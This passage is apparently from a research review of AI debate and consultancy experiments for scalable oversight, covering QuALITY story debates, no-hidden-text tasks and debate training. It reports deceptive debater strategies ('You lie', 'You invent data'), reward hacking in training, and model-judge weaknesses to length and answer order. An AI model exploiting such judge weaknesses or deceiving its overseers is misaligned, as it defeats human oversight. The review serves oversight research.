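When abstentions are excluded, the arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy under either scheme. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments, and the average was above 7 out of 10 for both sides. At least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. However, the researchers noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to dispute, and thought these especially unsuited to the format.

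### People debating before people

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did not give judges the story at all. The 19 participants both debated and judged, though never in the same debate. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal argument.

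The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as coming from the story. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The adviser had twice the space, so that the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate.

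The researchers ranked the judges by their average score on this formula:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at once scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and then says 90% scores about −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Honest probabilities give the best average score, and the rule penalizes overconfidence heavily.

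The judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). The margin of error is roughly six points either way for debate and nine for consultancy, so debate's advantage could be much smaller or larger than ten points. The calculation also treats the debates as independent, but they were not fully independent because stories and participants recurred. The researchers added the consultancies partway through, in June 2023. They partly controlled for this, but the comparison was not cleanly randomised.

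Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored better than −1, the score for answering 50% at the start. The average was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. Judges of consultancies were right three times out of four, but their average fell below −1 because they lost points for extra rounds and were sometimes confidently wrong. Debates also ended sooner, after an average of 2.7 rounds instead of 4, and showed the judge only 3.5% of the story.

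Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as the debater or adviser and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. When advising for the wrong answer, GPT-4 misled judges only 13% of the time, whereas human advisers misled them 40% of the time. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked safe mainly because the model was bad at deceiving people.

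### Language models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from debates between language models. The main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, with up to 150 words per debater in each round. Consultants had 300 words per round so that the transcripts were equally long.

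The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21. They selected judges based on agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, to avoid selecting them by their score on known answers. The main test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgments.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they could only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Debate also had the advantage in every earlier trial that compared the two. The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate test with 24 other questions, so the gap between 60% and 88% is less exact than it looks. The 953 judgments all concern the same 47 questions, so they are much weaker evidence than judgments on 953 different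 questions would be.

GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when given the story. Debate thus closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge without the text and one with it. With neither the story nor a debate, the model scored 48%, no better than guessing. This suggests that it hadn't memorized the stories in training, although they are freely available online.

### What explains the different results

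| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Debaters | Debate compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | people | the same snippets without arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | up to 5 minutes per judgment | people | the same snippets without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | quotations only | people, GPT-4 | a single adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | quotations only | language models | a single adviser |

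The last column matters because the experiments tested different things. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the relevant snippets. The later ones tested whether a judge who has to rely on advisers does better with two opposed advisers than with one who may be lying. The results don't contradict each other, because debate can help in the second situation even if it doesn't in the first.

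Access to the text also made judges less dependent on the debaters. In 2022, judges could ignore an argument they distrusted and search the story themselves, and some did. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges could learn so much by skimming that the arguments added little. Their own judges could not search the story and had to rely on the debaters.

Interaction and extra rounds seem to matter less. Michael and colleagues thought it helped that judges could ask questions and that debaters never knew which round would be the last, since someone might always answer a lie. But Khan and colleagues used a fixed number of rounds, and their human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Their model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

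The incentives differed too. The 2022 crowdworkers had a reason to answer quickly, while the 2023 judges earned an hourly wage and competed on a leaderboard that rewarded honest probabilities, which may have made them more careful. Selecting good judges can't be the whole explanation, because the second 2022 experiment kept only the better half of its judges and still found no benefit from debate. Nobody changed these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is partly guesswork. The change of comparison and the loss of access to the story seem the most likely main causes.

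### Verified quotations

In the positive experiments, the judge has one source of information that doesn't require trusting anyone's argument. When a debater quotes the story, a program checks that the words appear in it. In Khan and colleagues' version, the program looks for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations.

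The quotation check is a small mechanical step inside a human judgment. Like a proof checker, it covers a narrow question. If the program works, a verified quotation appears in the story, but the judge must decide whether it supports the debater's answer. For example, if the story contains the sentence "It would be a lie to say that Kane trusted the machine," a debater can quote "Kane trusted the machine" and the program will verify it. The program will also reject an honest quotation with one word missing.

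A question from the second 2022 experiment shows how much the judge still has to decide. It asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them to bounty hunters, also unharmed. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer for the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters want their captives unharmed. The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

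A quotation can prove that the story contains a bounty hunter, but only the whole story can prove that it doesn't. Similarly, a single example can prove that an exploit exists but not that none does. Debate helps because the opponent has also read the story and has every reason to quote a passage about a bounty hunter if there is one. If the opponent quotes no such passage, the judge has some evidence that none exists. A judge who hears only one adviser lacks this evidence, because the adviser may be leaving the passage out.

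Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contribute by giving GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The judge did worse with arguments alone than with both, since a debater could then make up a plot to suit the wrong answer, but much better with quotations alone. Parrish's crowdworkers had also done slightly better with snippets alone than with snippets and arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

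Much of debate's benefit here may therefore come from two opposed parties searching a text for evidence, with a program checking that their quotations match it. The prose around the quotations seems to help the wrong side more than the right one, at least with a model judge. This is a problem for any plan to use debate where there is nothing to quote. Khan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and expect that useful debates will need verifiable evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

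### What misled the judges

The researchers behind both positive experiments read through the debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes. One verdict could have several. The figures are shares of the wrong verdicts in each setting:

| Cause | Michael and colleagues: debate | consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate | consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | – | 52% | – | 74% |
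| Honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge missed something in plain view | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |

In consultancy, the usual problem was that the judge never saw some of the evidence. A dishonest adviser quoted passages that fitted the wrong answer and left out the one that refuted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if the adviser offered none, the judge couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or honestly had none.

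In debate, the most common cause of wrong verdicts was a poor performance by the honest side. Often the honest debater didn't quote a sentence from the story that would have settled the matter. Both research teams take this as a hopeful sign, because better debaters should make fewer such mistakes. But Michael and colleagues point out that better debaters will also be better at defending wrong answers. Their study covers only about 25 wrong verdicts in each setting, so its percentages are rough.

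Some mistakes came from the judges' habits. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could refute a lie. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so the debaters could not answer the new reasoning. Requiring one more round would prevent both. Judges were also overconfident when they were at least 95% sure about a human debate, since they were right 88% of the time.

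By contrast, the human judges in the 2024 experiment were underconfident in debates, though the form capped their confidence at 95%. Excluding verdicts on finished debates that judges held with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. This is useful for oversight because doubtful cases can go to someone else.

Accuracy in debates also rose, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, when the researchers pooled several human judges' votes and weighted them by confidence. Five fully independent judges who are each right 88% of the time would reach about 98.6% by majority vote, so much of the human error must have been independent. But there were only 47 questions, so 98% means about one wrong answer. Some of the improvement may also come from pooling different debates on the same question, which would cancel the debaters' mistakes rather than the judges'. Repeated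 votes by GPT-4-Turbo added only about four percentage points, with no further gain after three votes.

The model judges also had biases that have nothing to do with the story:

- They preferred longer arguments. Debaters told to write 200 or 300 words won more often than the same models told to write 100, even when the longer arguments were less truthful.
- Some verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the worst for this, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident.
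- They were overconfident in general.
- They sometimes believed unverified quotations, despite instructions not to.

Khan and colleagues dealt with the first two problems by limiting the length of arguments and running every debate in both orders. The last problem is more basic, because a mechanical check doesn't help if the judge disregards its result.

Human judges have some of these faults too. Parrish's crowdworkers chose an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument, although correct and incorrect arguments were equally long on average. In the 2024 experiment, the order of the answers had little effect on human judges who read a debate, but a noticeably larger effect on those who had no information to help them choose.

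### What happens when debaters become more persuasive

If debate works, training the debaters to win should make the judge more accurate, because telling the truth should be the better way to win. Khan and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They made 20 debaters of different strength from four language models, by letting each choose the most persuasive of several drafts, revise its drafts in response to criticism, or both. A tournament gave every debater an Elo rating, as in chess, from which one can predict who wins:

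P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The best debater was rated 141 on the Elo scale, and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was rated −60. Under the Elo formula, the best debater should convince the judge about 76% of the time when the two debate each other and take turns defending each answer.

Debaters won more often when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. In debates between two copies of the same debater, the judge was more accurate when the debater was stronger. In consultancy, however, the judge was less accurate when the adviser was more persuasive, because advisers improved most at defending wrong answers. Some studies of human evaluators have found that ordinary training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing.

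The result partly carried over to people. Human judges were less accurate with weaker debaters, but they were no more accurate with a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 than with GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated −60. Evidently, somewhat different things persuade model judges and people, so a debater selected to persuade one may not be the best for the other.

Choosing the best of 16 drafts also puts much less pressure on the judge than training does. The debaters had learned to be honest in earlier training, and often conceded when they had to argue for something false. A model that had learned to deceive might behave quite differently. Michael and colleagues similarly worry that their human debaters may never have found the best dishonest strategies.

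*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment with a model trained by debating copies of itself. On easier questions, a model judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder ones, the figures were 65.7% and 56.7%. In a fairer comparison, the judge read two consultants who argued for different answers and didn't respond to each other. It was then right 82.2% of the time on the easier questions and 62.0% on the harder ones. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant thus came from hearing both sides, and rebuttals added little except perhaps on hard questions. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates.

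The most recent study of the four-option stories looks at strategies instead of models. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 short instructions for a debater, five in each of seven families such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The deception family included "You lie" and "You invent data". Debaters following these instructions competed before a model judge. After each of 20 generations, the researchers removed the worse half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. In one family, inept persuasion, they kept the worst instructions instead, as a control.

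One version of the experiment kept instructions that won debates. The other kept pairs of instructions if the judge reached the correct answer. Reedi and colleagues compared accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new ones. The drop in accuracy was smaller for instructions selected for winning, by up to 13.94 percentage points, in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. These instructions were often at least as accurate on new questions as those selected for correct answers.

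The researchers think that selection for truth favors instructions that happen to suit the questions used, while an instruction that has to beat many opponents must work more generally. That seems plausible, but the effect was clearest with very few questions, and some runs used only three. At 100 questions, the middle-sized model did slightly better with selection for truth. In one run, persuasiveness and accuracy on new questions were strongly correlated (r = 0.892), though the inept family may have inflated the figure by adding strategies that were bad at both. All debaters and judges were versions of Qwen 2.5 rather than people.

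In an example run with the smallest model and 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Selection for winning had raised the judge's accuracy overall, although it had also produced deceptive strategies that worked on this judge. Reedi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use persuasion as the only objective. Rewriting instructions for 20 generations is very little optimisation compared with training a large model.

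### The limits of these designs

Every question in these experiments can be answered from a text short enough to read in one sitting, and the debaters can quote it. This may be why Michael and colleagues had no significant trouble with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither side can locate. A debater who suspects that a claim about a story is false can check the text, but there may be no such text in a dispute about an unproved theorem or the effects of a new drug.

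In the QuALITY experiments, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the story. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debates on general knowledge and reasoning questions without a hidden text. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate did worse on nearly every benchmark than asking the model directly. When GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, debate didn't help the judge either. Khan and colleagues attributed these results to the judge's limited ability to weigh arguments and suggested trying again with better models. Kenton and colleagues in 2024 and Carro and colleagues in 2026 have since tested debate without a hidden text.

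The human judges were also unusually good and had unusual reasons to be careful. They were debate-team members, researchers, or the 21 of 30 people who passed screening, and all of them had time to read a few hundred words closely. Their skill still varied a lot. The better half of the judges in the 2023 experiment were right in at least 90% of human debates, so with an average of 84%, some of the others must have been much weaker. A company that needs a million verdicts may not be able to hire only from the top half.

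The judges also rarely had an opinion beforehand. In 91% of the 2023 debates, they began within five points of 50%. The experiments therefore couldn't test belief bias, one of the main doubts about human judges in the original debate proposal. The researchers had also left out questions on which careful readers disagreed, but the debaters still rated about 10% of the remaining questions as completely arguable.

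The models in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are several generations old, so the 76% figure does not estimate how well a current model would judge. The more lasting problem is that all these accuracies are averages over ordinary questions, while soundness concerns the worst case. Human judges reached the wrong verdict in 12% of debates, even though the debater arguing for the wrong answer had only picked the best of 16 drafts. Nobody would use a proof checker that accepted invalid proofs that often. But a proof checker cannot judge answers to many of the questions in QuALITY, such as how a character in a story feels about an advertisement.

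## Debate experiments without a hidden text

Someone overseeing a very capable AI system may see all the evidence but have too little skill or knowledge to evaluate it. Experimenters imitate this by having a strong model debate before a weaker model, or before a person who knows little about the subject. Everyone sees the same question, and nobody has a private text to quote from. A judge who can't see a story, by contrast, lacks information that one honest quotation can supply.

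### Nine tasks in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine datasets, with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the main debater and adviser, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models. In three datasets, including QuALITY, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six had no hidden material and included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. One set of graduate-level science questions appeared in both groups, once with a hidden article that explained the answer and once without it.

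Debate beat consultancy on every dataset. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score only 50%. A judge who answers alone is a more informative baseline. Debate beat this baseline on datasets with a hidden article, though it did no better than a judge who could read the article. On datasets with nothing hidden, debate had a small advantage over the baseline or none. Extra turns, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning by the judge made little difference.

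Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems. With a single adviser, the judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent led the judge to reject slightly more right answers but accept far fewer wrong ones. That is a good exchange if the verdicts are used for training, since training on wrongly accepted answers would reinforce the mistakes the adviser already makes.

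The researchers suspected that the language models they used as judges were poorly prepared, because developers train such models mostly to answer questions and evaluating a debate may be an unfamiliar task. They suggested training models to judge debates and repeating the comparison with human judges.

### Ten topics and 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed the same debates to people and models. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that many people haven't followed closely, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. For each they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false, along with a general belief behind each side. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such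 flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. The general belief behind the false statement is that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of which made three statements of at most 100 words. The debater on the false side had to argue from the false general belief throughout. In the example, it had to deny that working supersonic aircraft existed while its opponent described Concorde. A dishonest debater free to choose its own story would probably pick one that was easier to defend. However, no program checked quotations, and participants were told not to look anything up, so they had only the arguments and what they already knew.

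Each participant first chose between the two general beliefs, then between the two specific statements, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate, they chose again. The researchers kept the numbers of people who held the true and the false general belief roughly equal, so that they could see whether debate corrected mistakes as well as whether it caused them.

| What participants read | People | Right before | Right after |
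|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a question about a different detail | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single consultant, whom they could question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, before discussing it with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The last two group sizes follow from the published percentages. The groups add up to 493, slightly fewer than the paper's stated total of 507.

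### How strong the human result is

The paper's main result is that the share of people who were right rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, or from 38 to 53 of the 92 people. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. If switches were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. The p-value was 0.028 after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, so the improvement is probably real.

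It is less clear that these people ended up better than chance. They got 53 of 92 answers right. Guessing would get 46 right on average, and would miss that average by at least 7 in either direction about 17% of the time. Their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%.

The group improved so much partly because it started so low. The other four groups began between 50.5% and 52.0%, and nobody had read anything at that point, so the first group may just have been unlucky. Such a group tends to score closer to its usual level the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. If everyone had a 25% chance of changing their answer after the debate, whether it was right or wrong, about 13.5 of the 54 people who were wrong would become right, and about 9.5 of the 38 who were right would become wrong. The group would gain four right answers, but it actually gained 15. By this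 estimate, regression explains roughly a quarter of the improvement.

The two discussion experiments provide better evidence, because their participants also read a debate and answered again on their own before talking to anyone. Combined with the first group, these 324 people were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. Because they started close to 50%, regression to the mean can't explain much of the gain, so ten percentage points is a better estimate of what debate added than sixteen. The final figure is clearly above chance (p is about 0.002), though this calculation treats the 324 judgments as independent and many people judged the same questions.

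The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the paper suggests. After questioning a consultant, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. But the paper bases its claim that only debate improves accuracy on a separate before-and-after test for each method. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, and this nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. An advantage for debate is still believable, because Khan and colleagues had already found a clearer one with human judges and a hidden story. More worryingly, confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy, although accuracy had not improved, and by only ten points after debate.

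### Prior beliefs and voting

Unlike the reading-comprehension experiments, this one could test belief bias. After debate, people who held the false general belief went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, and people who held the true one went from 61.7% to 70.2%. The misinformed group improved more, but it also had more wrong answers to correct. Debate corrected 13 of its 36 wrong answers and 6 of the other group's 18, about a third in both. At least with these topics, a false belief didn't make people noticeably harder to correct, though the numbers are small.

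These were weak beliefs about unfamiliar subjects, and average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, where people are likely to have firmer opinions. According to Carro and colleagues, debate beat consultancy in this experiment too, but people started out more accurate and gained less. Model judges given a persona were more accurate than both people and models without a persona.

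The best human result came from voting. The researchers grouped 216 participants into 72 juries of three who had read the same debate, and counted the votes afterwards. The majority was right in 62.5% of juries. This gain is what simple averaging would predict, since three people who are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently will have a correct majority about 63% of the time. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the figure to 65.3%, or two more juries out of 72. Even with weighted votes, juries with a misinformed majority were right only 44.4% of the time, as one would expect when people share the same errors. People who discussed the debate with others for a few minutes became more confident but not more accurate, as their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

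Confidence did carry some information. When the researchers kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy was 74%.

The answer key may contain errors. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no specialist checked them. One of the general beliefs counted as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might well dispute.

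### Whether people really outperform models

Language models judged the same debates with mixed overall results, hence the second half of the paper's title. However, the models already knew most of the answers, so they had far less room to improve than people did. The table shows separately how many wrong answers the debate corrected and how many right answers it turned wrong, because a change in accuracy combines the two. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

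| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| 324 people | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
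| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only the change for GPT-5.2 is statistically significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but not significantly (p = 0.068), and it fell slightly more with a consultant than with a debate.

Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, and all five kept at least as large a share of their right answers. A judge that started at 41.3% and corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers at GPT-5.2's rates would finish at about 66%, ahead of the 92 people. If people started at 85% and kept the rates of the larger group, they would fall to about 77%, which could be read as evidence that debate harms human judges. These projections are rough because each model's correction rate is based on 30 mistakes or fewer and might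 change with the starting point. A model may also correct a mistake because an argument triggers recall of a fact from its training, which isn't the same as judging well. Still, the data don't show that people make better use of a debate than models do.

To leave the models more room to improve, Carro and colleagues assigned each one a general belief in its instructions. The belief was true for half the judgments and false for the other half, which brought starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Both gains are significant and about as large as the ten-point gain for people. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy barely changed, because debate raised it when the assigned belief was true and lowered it when the belief was false.

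It is unclear what this version measures. The instructions told the models to respond from the assigned perspective and not to rely on general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may be judging badly, or it may be following the instruction to respond from its assigned perspective. The people in the experiment held beliefs of their own, and nobody told them to defend those beliefs.

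Three small open models did worse after the debate even when they had no assigned belief, mostly because of the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no order effect. Verdicts from judges as sensitive to order as the small models are weak evidence of whether an argument is convincing.

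Juries of models also behaved differently from juries of people. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and seven copies did no better than three in any arrangement tried. Discussion helped only when the jury contained different models, but those jurors also had different personas, so either difference could explain the improvement.

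### When a critic helps a weaker model

Kenton's debaters usually had to defend assigned answers, which handicaps consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap by having a strong model, the proposer, defend its own answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle. A critic, which is absent from the consultancy version, then decides for itself whether to agree. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole problem and labels the answer right or wrong, as it would to provide rewards in training.

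The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Points gained from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
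| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points.

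The skill gap between debater and judge doesn't predict which judges benefit. On code, the judge in the last pair trails its debater by 13 points and gains nothing, while the judge in the first pair trails by less than nine and gains a lot. Elasky and colleagues propose instead that, for the judge to benefit, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections against the problem. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at making this distinction. Those judges also checked much less once a critic had spoken, and reported the critic's disagreement as testimony.

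Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so this experiment can't show which one matters more, and five pairs are too few for a general rule. The proposal does help explain the earlier results. With a hidden story, the debaters always knew something the judge didn't, and a program checked the quotations, whereas the judge has to do the checking when there is no hidden story. For code, a critic can save the judge most of that work by naming an input on which the program fails. A single critique accounted for most of the gain here, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

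### Advisers who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced debate with a kind of mediation. Two strong models that disagree look for the point that causes their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. The researchers tested this on 620 very difficult questions, from science and other fields, that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly.

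| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Advisers who may change their minds | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's first answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

These figures are averages over two weak judges and two pairs of advisers. Debate did badly, given that picking an adviser at random would have been right 50% of the time, since one of the two answers was always right. The mediated version did much better, but slightly worse than always trusting the better adviser, which would require knowing which one that was.

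The weak judge also contributed very little. The advisers agreed in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of those 607 cases. So the advisers were deciding the question, and the judge would have accepted a wrong consensus just as readily. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. This may be a good way to get answers from models one trusts, but an overseer can't take that reliability for granted. With a stronger judge, GPT-4, debate did slightly better.

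### Debaters trained to win

The debaters in all these experiments were ordinary models given a prompt. Training, by contrast, gives debaters many attempts to learn what the judge rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cited earlier for its warning about exploitation, describes debate training on difficult mathematics problems. One model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

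When Alice trained without Bob, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy rose and then fell, because she was learning ways to win the judge's approval that had little to do with mathematics. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when she trained directly on the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but with Bob her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

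This worked only because the researchers limited Bob to 150 words. Without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. This judge, too, preferred longer arguments. The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely conceded, since he earned more by objecting.

In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the true verdict. He learned to do this only slowly, although he could learn to recognise right and wrong solutions himself. So even a debater who knows the truth and is rewarded for arguing for it may fail to convince a weak judge.

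The paper also describes two related studies. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics and found that the solver became more accurate, while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The task may explain the difference, because their solver could already do most of the problems and had little left to learn. Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the best of several drafts instead of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising it added little. All three results show that an opponent can make the solver better, but they differ on whether the judge stays reliable. The safeguard that worked was a word limit, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

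### A language model in place of a human judge

A language model judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate people would be. Khan's human judges were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, but on Carro's topics the larger models were more accurate than people by 20 points or more. The difference can go either way because it depends heavily on what the judge already knows. Confidence also relates to accuracy differently in people and models. Confident people in Carro's experiments were right more often, whereas models assigned a false belief reported confidence above 84 and were right less than a third of the time.

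Model judges are more useful for finding weaknesses in a protocol than for showing that it will work with human judges. If a critic can beat a model judge just by writing at length, the designers should fix that before they spend money on human judges. A protocol that passes such a test may still fail with human judges, who have other weaknesses. Debaters trained against a model learn that model's weaknesses, and the ways they learn to counter each other may not protect against the mistakes a person would make. None of the experiments described here trained debaters against human judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that human oversight of far more capable systems may fail in different ways, since the judge and debaters in its experiments are closely related models.

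Substituting a model for a human judge is not a problem when the scheme being tested uses a model as its judge. Elasky's failed pairs and Bob's long criticisms are then direct evidence about the scheme. Schemes that depend on people still need an experiment that gives the same debates to human and model judges, on questions neither can already answer, such as questions about findings published after the models' training ended.

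## How persuasion, time pressure and fatigue affect human evaluators

The judges in the debate experiments had a short transcript, enough time to read it, and an opposing debater who could point out lies. Someone who checks AI output for a living may have none of these, so the usual concerns about human judges, persuasion and fatigue, matter more in that job. The evidence for these concerns is uneven. Large, careful experiments show that AI systems are persuasive, but the experiment that measured how often people accept wrong answers was smaller and is disputed, and the best-known study of fatigue may have measured something else.

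### How far a conversation moves an opinion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a model, typically for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A baseline group instead chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

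The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in each skilled group won up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Persuader | Number of people | Points of agreement gained | AI's lead in points |
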